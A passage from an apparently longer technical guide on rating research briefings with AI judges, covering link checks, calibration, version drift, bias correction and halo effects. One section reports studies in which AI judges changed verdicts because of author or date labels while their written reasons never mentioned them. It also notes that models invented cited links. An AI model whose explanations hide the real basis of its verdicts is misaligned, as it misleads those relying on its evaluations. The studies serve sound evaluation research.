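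When the rater can't open a source, *CompareDR* instructs the judge not to treat the failed download as a contradiction. In the briefings, a citation to an unavailable document fails the first source-support question, but the claim may still be true.

### Dead links and archived copies

A broken link may have worked when the writer cited it, or the writer may have invented it. Rao and colleagues tried to determine which by looking up every broken address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They classed a link as stale if the archive held a copy and as invented if it didn't. For OpenAI's research agent, 10.1% of the links didn't open, but about two thirds of those had once been real pages. For four other OpenAI models, the archive had no copy of any broken link.

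This method can wrongly suggest that a writer invented a link, because the archive has not captured every page. Automated checks can also mistake a working page for a dead one. When Rao and colleagues opened a sample of pages that had blocked their software, 99.7% were live. A person should therefore open a link before the organisation calls it invented. Within those limits, the check takes few resources and works well. When three models could run it while writing, their share of broken links fell below 1%.

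The city may put a corrected edition of its accounts at the same address, so a reader who follows the link may check the verdict against the wrong document without noticing. The rater therefore saves a copy when giving the verdict, and records the date and the copy's hash. If the organisation publishes the hash with the score, anyone can check whether the saved file has since been changed.

The hash doesn't prove that the saved file ever matched the city's website, because an organisation could edit a page before saving it. A copy in an independent archive is better evidence of a match. If a source can't be archived this way because it is behind a paywall or contains private data, the organisation can keep the full copy itself, publish the hash and a short quotation, and let a reviewer inspect the file under an agreement.

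### Replacing judgement with rules that anyone can run

For some criteria, the organisation doesn't need a judge's opinion. In *ExecRubrics*, Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) have a language model translate a rubric into a program once, then use that program to score every answer. In one example, a rule applies when a patient mentions a penicillin allergy. It adds points for suggesting other drugs and deducts points for recommending amoxicillin without a warning. The same answer always gets the same score, and a reviewer who disagrees with it can point to the line of code they dispute.

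Dhole and colleagues tested the programs on pairs of answers, where guessing would be right about half the time:

| Dataset | Best program | AI judge with the written rubric | GPT-5.5 without a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArgQuality (arguments) | 91% | 76% | 90% |
| HelpSteer (general requests) | 75% | 62% | 79% |
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 53% | 52% | 64% |

These figures overstate the method's performance because they show only the best of nine programs for each dataset. The nine scored between 40% and 53% on HealthBench, so they were close to useless for telling good medical answers from bad ones. The judge that applied the written rubric, a fairly small model, did little better. The simplest programs were very fast, however, and the quickest set ran about 192 times faster than that judge.

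Code doesn't guarantee a correct score, but its mistakes are easier to find. One generated program set the maximum score for accuracy at 20, although the points it could award added up to only 19. A reviewer can find that error by reading the code, but would need many test cases to discover that a judge model never gives full marks. But published rules are also easier to exploit. A writer who learns that the program looks for the word "allergy" can include it without giving any useful advice.

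A program can check much of the source support in the briefings. It can test whether a link opens, find the quoted passage in the saved copy and compare the numbers. It would catch the mismatch between 4.2 and 2.4 million. But a simple rule that requires identical figures would also reject a yearly total of 2.4 million cited to a monthly cost of 200,000, which the third question allows. The programmer can add a rule for multiplying by twelve, but a reader is still needed to recognise that a footnote about fuel changes the answer.

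## Measuring the AI judge's accuracy, strictness and stability

Fixed rules can settle only some of the criteria. If the organisation gives the rest to an AI judge, it needs to know how often the judge is wrong, whether its mistakes tend to raise or lower the score, and whether it will score the same way next month. According to *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), answering any question about the judge itself requires either trusted labels to compare its scores with or several phrasings of its instructions.

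### Why agreement statistics are not enough

Most tests of AI judges report how well their scores agree with human scores. *Pearson's correlation*, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 when the scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Taking 20 points off every score the AI judge gives leaves *r* unchanged, so *r* can't measure how strict the judge is.

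*Quadratic weighted kappa* (QWK), the measure that Hong and colleagues used for RULERS, does respond to strictness. It compares the average squared gap between the human's and the judge's levels with the average expected if the judge's levels were shuffled at random among the items:

QWK = 1 − (average squared gap) ÷ (average squared gap after shuffling)

In the invented example below, people and three AI judges rate six briefings for source support on a scale from 0 to 4.

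| | Human | Judge X | Judge Y | Judge Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Briefing 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Briefing 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Briefing 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Briefing 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Briefing 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.67 | 1.67 | 2.5 |
| Correlation with human | | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| QWK with human | | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

Judges X and Y rank the briefings identically and have the same correlation, but Y always scores one level lower. If the organisation accepts briefings at level 3 or above, four pass on X's scores and one passes on Y's.

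Y has a lower QWK than X, and Z's is almost the same as Y's, but for a different reason. Adding one level to every one of Y's scores would make Y as good as X. Z's average is already right but its individual scores are scattered, so adding a constant wouldn't help. To tell Y and Z apart, the organisation also needs the average signed gap between the judge's scores and the human scores.

### An audit of 12 AI judges

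The gap can be very large. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested 12 models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen on 2,377 school essays. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, with human scores from 0 to 1,000. The other 1,400 were in English, each scored by two trained raters. Each model scored every essay three times, except that one became unavailable before the English round. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting data.

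On the Brazilian essays, the judges' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below it, a spread of 219 points. Their correlations with the human scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56. Six of the 12 are shown here:

| Judge | Average gap from human scores | Correlation | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
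| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

A team that chose its judge by correlation would pick Claude Opus 4.6, which scored essays 147 points too low on average. The team couldn't have clearly identified this strictness from QWK either, because Opus 4.6 and Nova Lite were almost equally strict, yet one had nearly twice the QWK of the other.

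The human scores for the Brazilian essays came from practice websites that gave no details about their raters, so some of the gaps may be due to generous human scoring. That would shift every judge's gap equally, so it wouldn't explain the 219-point spread among the judges. The English essays allow a firmer comparison because two trained raters scored them. Those raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the eleven judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it. Eleven averages would be expected to spread more widely than two, but the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters on a measure that allows for this.

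Strictness also seemed to depend on essay quality. On the Brazilian essays, the judges averaged 62 points too high on the weakest fifth and 216 too low on the strongest. Part of this is an artefact, because when human scores contain errors, the top fifth includes essays that people overrated, and any second scorer will look strict on those. To avoid this, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one rater's scores and compared the judges with the other rater. The pattern held in two of the four essay sets, disappeared in the third and reversed in the fourth. Adding the same number of points to every score may therefore correct the average but still treat strong writers unfairly.

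### Version changes and repeated scoring

The panel included five pairs of older and newer models, and all five changes shifted the average score on the Brazilian essays by more than chance could explain:

| Change | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

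A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two terms would have seen its average fall by 133 points even if its students wrote as well as before. Scores didn't move in one direction across the three Sonnet versions. All the judges ran on a single hosting platform, so changes in how the platform served the models may explain some of the shifts.

Scoring each essay several times made the scores steadier but didn't remove these gaps. When the same judge rescored the same essay, its scores had a standard deviation of about 43 points, which averaging three scores reduces to 25. Nine judges met the usual standard for consistency with one score per essay, and the other three needed two. But Sonnet 4.6 would still be 189 points below the human average after a hundred repetitions. The most accurate judge was closer to the human scores than the two trained raters were to each other on only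 one of the four sets of English essays.

Two of Sunkavalli's predictions failed. The first was that adjusting for strictness would change which judges agreed best with people. The adjustment swapped the order of 16 pairs of judges, but the largest swap involved a QWK difference of 0.029, well below the 0.107 that chance could produce. The test could detect only large reversals, so smaller ones may exist. The second was that new versions of a judge would show "silent drift", changing in strictness while QWK stayed the same. In four of the five version changes, QWK clearly changed too, so a team that tracks only agreement has some chance of noticing a new version.

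The audit is a preprint by a single independent researcher, who directed language models to do much of the data collection, analysis and drafting. Sunkavalli kept the record of the frozen plan private and uploaded a public copy only after collecting the data. However, the raw scores and code are public and the audit cost about $460, so another team could repeat it. The exact gaps won't carry over to other work, because the judges are no longer among the strongest models and their order of strictness on the English essays changed considerably when Sunkavalli paraphrased the rubric. An organisation therefore has to measure its own judge on its own rubric.

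### Anchor, calibrate, pin and re-score

The organisation could do this in four steps:

1. It chooses 30 to 100 briefings like those it will rate and has people score them under the frozen rubric. These form the anchor set.
2. It runs the judge on the same briefings and calibrates it. The simplest method is to add the average gap between human and judge to every later score.
3. It pins the judge by requesting a dated version of the model, because the provider can redirect a general name to a newer model without notice. It keeps the prompt and settings fixed as well.
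4. It re-scores the anchor set on a schedule and after any known change. If the scores have shifted, it calibrates again before comparing new scores with old ones.

Sunkavalli tested these remedies on the Brazilian essays. These tests were not part of the original plan, so they count as exploratory. The table shows the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) on essays that had played no part in the calibration:

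| Calibration | Typical error, average of 12 judges |
|---|---|
| None | 191 points |
| Average gap, 10 anchor essays | 167 |
| Average gap, 30 anchor essays | 162 |
| Average gap, 100 anchor essays | 160 |
| Straight-line fit, 100 anchor essays | 154 |
| Matching the whole distribution, 100 anchor essays | 178 |

Most of the gain came from the first ten essays. The most elaborate method did worse than the simple ones because it overfitted the anchor set. The remaining error, like Judge Z's, comes mainly from the judges and the people disagreeing about which essays were better, and calibration can't correct that.

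The benefit of calibration was clearer when scores were used to pass or fail essays. With a pass mark of 600 points, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before calibration. Calibration on 100 anchor essays cut this to 10% but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%. The total share of wrong decisions fell from 57% to 26%, which is still far too high for an exam. Sunkavalli concludes that no judge on the panel should make such decisions unassisted.

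For the fourth step, a small anchor set can be enough, because the monitor compares each essay with itself, so differences in quality between essays don't affect the result. It tests whether the average change in score is larger than chance would produce. Changes for individual essays had standard deviations of 47 to 104 points, so an average over 20 essays has a standard error of roughly 10 to 23. A shift of 133 points is easy to detect with that much error, but a shift of 19 isn't. With 20 essays, the monitor caught four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change required about 100 essays.

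Pinning doesn't guarantee that a judge will remain available. The hosting platform restricted access to Sonnet 4 midway through the audit, so that model has no English scores. An organisation that has stored the old judge's scores on the anchor set can still measure how the new judge differs.

An anchor set is only as trustworthy as its human scores. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that researchers often validate AI judges against human judgements that are doubtful or were made to answer a different question. They describe three papers that tested judges on the fluency ratings in SummEval, a set of news summaries. The human raters had used a single definition of fluency and a scale from 1 to 5, but the papers used different definitions, or none, and scales from 1–3 to 1–100. To avoid these problems, two people should separately score each anchor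 briefing using the judge's rubric, then settle their differences before any calibration.

### Correcting an average pass rate

For pass-or-fail verdicts, the anchor set gives the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of sound items it passes, and its *specificity*, the share of faulty items it rejects. Suppose the judge passes 90% of supported citations and rejects 80% of unsupported ones, so it wrongly passes the other 20%. If it passes 50% of all citations over many briefings, then about 43% of all citations are really supported, because (0.50 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) ≈ 0.43.

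The passes come from two groups. If θ is the true share of supported citations, *q*₁ the sensitivity, *q*₀ the specificity and *p* the judge's pass rate, then:

*p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ)

The first term counts the supported citations that the judge correctly passes, and the second counts the unsupported ones that it lets through. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for θ:

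θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) ÷ (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1) = (0.5 + 0.8 − 1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.3 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.43

The true share of supported citations is about 43%. As a check, if 429 of 1,000 citations are supported, the judge correctly passes 386 of them and wrongly passes 114 of the other 571, for a total of 500 passes.

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI judges and shows that the direction of the error depends on the true rate. With the same error rates, this judge makes the average too high for a collection of briefings in which fewer than two thirds of citations are supported, and too low for one in which more than two thirds are.

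The correction works for an average over thousands of citations because the judge's mistakes even out, but they may not even out over 20. If a briefing has 10 supported citations and 10 unsupported ones, this judge will pass 11 on average, but anything from 8 to 14 is common. The true rate is 50%, but the formula would give 29% for 8 passes and 71% for 14. For 3 passes it would give −7%. The formula also doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong, which is what the writer of a particular briefing wants to know. In the collection as a whole, 77% of the citations the judge passes are supported, as are about 9% of those it fails.

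The 43% is uncertain because the organisation has only estimated the judge's error rates. If people have labelled 100 supported and 100 unsupported citations, and the judge has scored 2,000 others, the formula from Lee and colleagues gives a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 51%. Almost all of that width comes from having only 200 human labels. Even if the judge scored an unlimited number of citations, the margin would shrink only from about 8 percentage points to 7.5.

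If the organisation only wants the average, it may do better without the judge. If people had instead labelled a random sample of 200 citations, the margin of error would have been about 7 points. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when using a judge is worthwhile. A judge that is equally good at passing sound items and rejecting faulty ones must be right more than about 85% of the time on each. None of the seven judges they tested on one set of human preferences met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier set. An organisation may still need the judge to score every briefing, because people can't check them all.

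A more serious problem arises when a judge's error rates differ between the systems being compared. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used AI judges to compare two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points ahead, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models made the result worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind with an interval that firmly excluded the true difference.

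This happened because the judge was much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which was 0.38 for Qwen and only 0.09 for Gemma. Dividing by a small number magnifies any mistake in the assumed error rates. Fiedler got better results by using separate human labels for each model and a different formula. The formula starts from the human pass rate in the labelled sample and adjusts it by part of the difference between the judge's pass rates on the full set and on that sample. This put Gemma ahead, but its lead of 14.9 points was still too large.

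Lee and colleagues prefer the older correction because it remains valid when the share of sound items differs between the anchor set and the set being scored. That holds only if the judge's error rates stay the same, an assumption that failed in Fiedler's test and could fail for the briefings too. Suppose good writing makes the judge pass 40% of unsupported citations instead of 20%. If the judge then passes 50% of the citations in well-written briefings, only 20% of those briefings' citations are supported, but a correction using the old error rate would give 43%. The organisation should therefore include both well-written and badly written briefings in the anchor set and check the judge's error rates for each.

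### Prompts, rating scales and the numbering of levels

The judge's error rates depend on its instructions as much as on the model. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) combined ten models, three levels of prompt detail and four rating scales. They had each combination rate over 500 sentences for positive or negative sentiment and about 500 others for toxicity. After conversion to a scale from 1 to 7, a judge's mean score typically differed from the human mean by only 0.11 points.

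For toxicity, however, changing the scale alone moved the mean by up to 0.93 points. Most of this shift came from the −3 to 3 scale, on which judges rated sentences as too toxic. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that the judges treated 0 as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint between harmless and extremely toxic. With that scale excluded, the choice of scale made an average difference of only 0.07 points. Longer prompts with examples also reduced the problem.

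In a second task, the judges were given the correct answers to 600 difficult questions and decided whether other answers to them were right. They were 96.5% accurate on average, although this may overstate their accuracy because the reference labels came partly from the judges' own majority verdicts. More detailed prompts hardly changed the accuracy but made the judges stricter. Wrong answers marked correct fell from 81% of errors with the short prompt to 52% with the long one, or from roughly 17 to 11 of the approximately 21 errors per 600 answers. The model mattered more than the prompt, and reducing the reasoning before the verdict made no meaningful difference.

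Even the numbers attached to the levels can affect a verdict. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the numbering of rubrics, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 very poor, and left the criteria unchanged. A judge that follows the descriptions should simply give 1 where it used to give 5. The team converted the reversed scores back to the original scale and counted how often they matched the first scores exactly. Since judges don't always repeat themselves, it also ran the original rubric twice. On SummEval, three of the seven judges did as follows:

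| Judge | Same score when repeated | Same score when reversed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 24.9 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 points |

Gemma repeats itself almost perfectly under the normal numbering, so the reversal accounts for much more of its disagreement than of GPT-5.4's, even though the two look equally robust on the reversed scores alone. Across the seven judges and five test sets, the difference between the normal and reversed numbering exceeded 2 points in 30 of 35 cases. On SummEval, it was usually smallest for whether a summary agrees with its source, which a judge can check against a text, and larger for coherence and relevance.

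The average of a normal and a reversed score agreed better with human ratings than a single score did in 13 of 14 cases. But two scores are usually better than one, and Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage over averaging two scores in the same direction. They didn't test pass-or-fail verdicts, which have no levels to renumber, though the wording of "pass" and "fail" might matter in a similar way. The organisation should freeze the judge's prompt and scale together with the rubric, and treat a change in either the prompt or the scale as it would treat a new model.

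### An interval around the overall score

Suppose an AI judge had given all 65 verdicts on Briefing A. To estimate how far the judge's errors might move the score of 67, the organisation first has people check a sample of the judge's verdicts on briefings with similar scores. It records the share of passes they uphold and the share of fails they overturn. Suppose these shares are 77% and 9% for source support, as in the example above, and 90% and 10% for the other dimensions.

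The expected number of true passes for accuracy is then 18 × 0.9 + 12 × 0.1 = 17.4. At 1.33 points per claim, that gives 23.2 points instead of 24. Each verdict also adds variance equal to *s*(1 − *s*) times the square of the points it is worth, where *s* is the probability that it is a true pass.

| Dimension | Judge's passes and fails | Expected true passes | Expected points | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
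| Accuracy | 18 and 12 | 17.4 | 23.2 | 4.8 |
| Source support | 10 and 10 | 8.6 | 12.9 | 5.8 |
| Coverage | 9 and 1 | 8.2 | 16.4 | 3.6 |
| Clarity | 5 and 0 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 1.8 |
| Overall | 42 and 23 | 38.7 | 61.5 | 16.0 |

The standard deviation is the square root of 16, or 4 points, and the 95% interval is 61.5 ± 7.8, or about 54 to 69. The interval is centred below 67 because Briefing A has more passes that could become fails than the reverse. If another briefing's interval is about as wide and its errors are independent, the two scores would have to differ by about 11 points for the judge's errors to be an unlikely explanation of the difference.

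The arithmetic relies on the weighted mean, so for a geometric mean or a minimum the organisation can instead run a simulation. It can flip verdicts at random with the same probabilities, recalculate the score, repeat both steps several thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the results. To allow for the limited size of the human-checked sample, it can draw a new random sample of those briefings, with repeats allowed, before each recalculation.

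Both methods assume that errors in different verdicts are independent. If the judge misreads one table on which five claims depend, all five verdicts may be wrong together, and the true interval is wider than the calculated one. A more robust method is to have people give every verdict on each anchor briefing and compare their overall score with the judge's. The range containing the middle 95% of those gaps reflects the effect of errors that occur together. But a hundred anchor briefings would require 6,500 human verdicts, so a small organisation may have to use the simpler calculation and state that it assumes independent errors.

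These intervals don't include the effect of choosing different weights, which needs its own range. Even without that effect, the range of 54 to 69 is wide enough to change a decision. A buyer who accepts only briefings above 65 would accept Briefing A on the judge's score of 67, but under these assumptions there is only about a one in five chance that its true score is above 65. Before the buyer decides, a person should recheck some of the verdicts, starting with the ten citations that the judge passed, because that group adds the most uncertainty.

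## Testing whether the breakdown explains the score

A buyer who rechecks the verdicts on Briefing A can find out how many are right, but not how the AI judge arrived at them. The judge may have rated the briefing as a whole, somewhere in the high sixties, then filled in dimension scores, verdicts and reasons to match. That breakdown would look the same as one that the score was based on. But if a writer fixes the faults it lists, the score may hardly change, and if a reviewer refutes a stated reason, the judge may give the same verdict with a new reason.

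### Asking for a total or computing it

Suppose the organisation asks the judge for an overall score as well as the four dimension scores. The judge gives Briefing A 60, 50, 90 and 100 on the dimensions and 72 overall. The stated weights give 67, which leaves 5 points unexplained. The judge may have weighted the dimensions differently, responded to something the rubric leaves out, or arrived at 72 before scoring the dimensions. Asking for the total last helps, because a language model writes its answer in order and an early total can influence the scores after it. But an overall impression formed while the model reads the briefing could still influence them.

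The alternative is to ask the judge only for its 65 verdicts and have a program apply the aggregation rule, so the 67 follows from the verdicts by construction. This is the better design for a published score because a reviewer can trace every point to a verdict, though the verdicts themselves may still be wrong.

### Schematic adherence

Where a judge does give its own total, the dimension scores should at least predict it. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, call the strength of that prediction *schematic adherence*. They measure it by regression, which finds the weights that best predict the overall score from the dimension scores. For the briefings, the equation would be:

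overall score = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × accuracy + *b*₂ × source support + *b*₃ × coverage + *b*₄ × clarity + remainder

The remainder is the part of each overall score that the dimensions fail to predict. The measure of fit is:

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared remainders) ÷ (sum of squared gaps between each overall score and the average)

An *R*² of 1 means the dimension scores predict the total exactly, and 0 means they do no better than always guessing the average. Feuer and colleagues also fit a more flexible equation, which adds terms for the square of each dimension score and the product of each pair, and they report the higher *R*² of the two.

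They applied this to Arena-Hard Auto, a test in which a judge compares two models' answers to each of 500 difficult questions. The judge rated the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and gave an overall verdict in the same response.

| Judge | Variance left unexplained | *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% | 0.48 |
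| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% | 0.39–0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% | 0.10–0.13 |

These models are now old, so the range matters more than the ranking. A later paper, *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026), describes a low value as a sign that the verdicts depart from the rubric in ways that no weighting of the dimensions can capture. That seems too strong, because the judge was instructed to consider how much each criterion should count for the type of question. It might weight correctness heavily for a coding question and style heavily for a poem. No single set of weights would then fit its verdicts, even though it followed its instructions.

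When Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into one chess-style rating per model, *R*² rose to about 0.998. They conclude that the ratings hide disorder in the underlying verdicts. Part of the rise may come from averaging over hundreds of questions, which evens out a judge's deviations on individual questions. Either way, a close fit between averages is little help to the writer of a single briefing.

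A high *R*² on single items can mislead too. The regression fits its own weights, so a high *R*² doesn't show whether the judge used the stated ones. A judge that swapped the weights of accuracy and clarity would give Briefing A 79 and Briefing B 55. If it did this consistently, *R*² would still be 1.

*R*² is also high when all the dimension scores move together, which can happen even if the judge assessed none of the dimensions separately. Suppose the judge forms a general impression of a briefing, gives it as the overall score, and produces each dimension score by adding a little random variation to it. If the variation has a quarter of the variance of the impression, any two dimensions correlate at 0.8 and *R*² is about 0.94.

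With few items, the flexible equation can produce a high *R*² by chance. For four dimensions it has 14 terms, so if the overall scores of 30 briefings were assigned at random, *R*² would still average 14 ÷ 29, or about 0.48. With 500 judgements and five dimensions, as in Arena-Hard Auto, the average would be only about 0.04. Taking the higher of the two *R*² values doesn't correct for this chance fit, because the flexible equation includes the simple one and can't fit the same data worse. Fitting the equation on some of the briefings and calculating *R*² on the rest does.

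An organisation that has published its weights doesn't need the regression. It can apply them to the judge's dimension scores and report how far the judge's own total differs from the weighted total, which was 5 points in the example above.

### Halo and correlated dimensions

A judge's dimension scores may rise and fall together because a general impression influences them all, which is known as a halo effect. They may also do so because strong models tend to be more correct, more complete and better written than weak ones, so even a perfect judge's rankings would correlate. On Arena-Hard Auto, the rankings by different criteria correlated above 0.93 for most pairs. Feuer and colleagues take this as evidence that the judges couldn't tell the criteria apart, but real differences between the models could also explain some of the correlation.

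In Sunkavalli's audit of 12 essay judges, the average correlation between dimensions ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 for the AI judges, compared with 0.54 to 0.74 for trained human raters on a sample of English essays. Sunkavalli attributes these correlations mainly to real differences in ability, since a student who organises an essay well usually also has good grammar.

Researchers can use a statistical model to try to remove the part of the correlation that comes from the essays. The remainder, called *residual halo*, averaged 0.26 for the AI judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. The result depends heavily on how it is calculated. The same human raters had residual halo of 0.00 to 0.26 when the model included only people, and 0.36 to 0.59 when it also included the AI judges. Sunkavalli therefore considers comparisons between studies with different set-ups uninterpretable, including the one planned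 for the audit.

A controlled change, like the dead-link test for source support, gives a clearer answer. The organisation could have an editor rewrite Briefing A in clumsy prose, keeping every claim, figure and citation, and have a second person confirm that the content is unchanged. The clarity score should fall, and the other three should stay at 60, 50 and 90. If the number of claims that pass falls from 18 to 14, the writing has influenced the accuracy verdicts and lowered the overall score by 5.3 points, on top of the drop due to clarity.

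### One criterion at a time, or the whole rubric at once

Halo might be weaker if the judge answered each criterion in a separate request, without seeing its other verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran three language models both ways on 5,003 combinations of a text and a criterion, all with human labels. Their main aim was to see whether a much cheaper kind of model could replace these judges. One such model is Jev, a commercial classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. Jev's verdicts stayed fixed, so they offer a common point of comparison:

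| | One criterion at a time | Whole rubric at once |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of GPT-5.6 Luna, as a multiple of Jev's | 29 | 16 |
| Cost of Gemini 3.8 Flash | 325 | 182 |
| Cost of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 66 | 54 |
| Comparisons with Jev, out of 27, that showed a significant difference in accuracy | 8 | 7 |
| Verdicts that repeated Jev's answer on its most confident errors | 96.0% | 96.8% |

Separate requests cost about 1.8 times as much for the first two judges. The increase was smaller for DeepSeek, though the platform also routed its requests differently in the two runs. These increases were modest given how many more requests the judges had to answer, but the extra spending changed little in the comparison with Jev. These figures measure how often judges were right, so they do not directly show whether one verdict influenced another, which is the halo effect.

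The last row suggests that a second judge is an unreliable check on the first. If the judges' errors were independent, about half of the verdicts would have repeated Jev's wrong answer, but nearly all of them did in both modes. Asking about each criterion separately may keep a judge's verdicts from influencing one another, but it doesn't stop different judges from making the same mistake.

Changing the mode can also shift the scores. When Feuer and colleagues had their judges score the five criteria separately, the models' ranking stayed the same but their scores changed considerably. An organisation that switches modes therefore has to recalibrate.

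Separate requests also don't remove halo if each one contains the whole briefing, because the judge still sees the elegant prose while it checks a figure. Many criteria don't require the whole briefing. To judge citation 8, for example, the judge needs only the reference, the cited page, and claim 12 with enough context to identify the programme and the year. If the request contains only these, the style of the rest of the briefing can't affect the verdict. The judge does have to read the full text to assess clarity and coverage.

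### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An AI judge usually writes a reason for each verdict. One way to test whether that reason led to the verdict is to add something irrelevant to the judge's instructions, then check whether the verdict changes and whether the written reason mentions the addition.

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, did this with 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions (ELI5) and 100 pairs of short stories (LitBench). GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had to choose the better text in each pair and give a brief reason. A label stated who had supposedly written each text, or when. The team then swapped the labels and left the texts unchanged. Some of the results were:

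| Judge and texts | Labels on first and second text | First text chosen | First text chosen after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answers | Written in 2025, written in 1950 | 72% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers | Written in 2025, written in 1950 | 58% | 42% |
| GPT-4o, answers | Expert, unknown source | 62% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories | Human, language model | 83% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories | Written in 2025, written in 1950 | 77% | 73% |

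None of the explanations, in any condition, mentioned a label; they cited qualities such as clarity and completeness. With only 100 pairs, the smallest shifts could be chance, but a fall from 72% to 42% is unlikely to be. That fall means the label decided at least 30 of the 100 verdicts. The stated reasons may have been the real ones in many of the other verdicts, but a reader can't tell which. A broader study, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), likewise concludes that judges often decide consistently for reasons that their explanations leave out.

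A label is sometimes relevant, since an answer from 1950 could well be out of date. But if the judge used the date for that reason, its explanation should have included the date. The organisation can avoid much of the problem by removing the author's name, employer and date from a briefing before judging, except for criteria that need them.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) removed almost all quality differences from the comparison. In most of their tests, the two texts were paraphrases of the same summary by the same model, so the right verdict was a tie. Five small open models judged the texts with no labels, with true labels saying what kind of system had written each one, with those labels reversed, and with meaningless but credible badges. In a fifth condition, the judge saw the reversed labels first and the true ones only after giving its verdict.

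In that last condition, judges that simply gave a verdict and a short reason changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases, although no word of either summary had changed. Asking them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency first made almost no difference (76% to 82%). What helped was a procedure that Tapwal and colleagues call *Proof-Before-Preference*:

1. The judge writes notes on each criterion, with quotations, and gives no verdict.
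2. The system locks the notes so that the judge can't edit them.
3. The judge scores each criterion from the locked notes alone.
4. The scores determine the verdict.

With this procedure, the judges changed their verdict in only 5% to 22% of cases. They also called many more pairs a tie, but the extra ties alone don't seem to explain the improvement. Judges that only considered the four criteria also declared ties on most unlabelled pairs (71% to 84%), and they still changed their verdicts once they saw labels.

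In one test, a list of criteria even made the judges easier to mislead. When Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text, it won 4 to 11 percentage points more often with the simplest prompt, 9 to 14 points more often with the four criteria, and at most 2 points more often with locked notes. So asking for a breakdown may only lead the judge to reward length under more headings.

Even when reversed labels left the verdict the same, the explanations also changed, differing from the originals by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. These figures are hard to take literally because, by the paper's formula, they would make the two explanations almost opposite in meaning, which is unlikely when both support the same verdict. The results on verdicts are easier to interpret, but they lack confidence intervals and cover only small models and summaries.

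The organisation can use the same procedure for its briefings. One request would ask the judge for the passages relevant to a criterion, and software would save them. A second request would give the judge only the criterion and those passages, and ask for a verdict. The judge could still choose passages selectively, but a reviewer would know exactly what the verdict was based on.

### The change test

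Adding a misleading label shows whether something irrelevant affects a verdict. The organisation also needs to know whether the evidence affects it. In the change test, someone alters the evidence for one criterion and checks that only that criterion's verdict changes.

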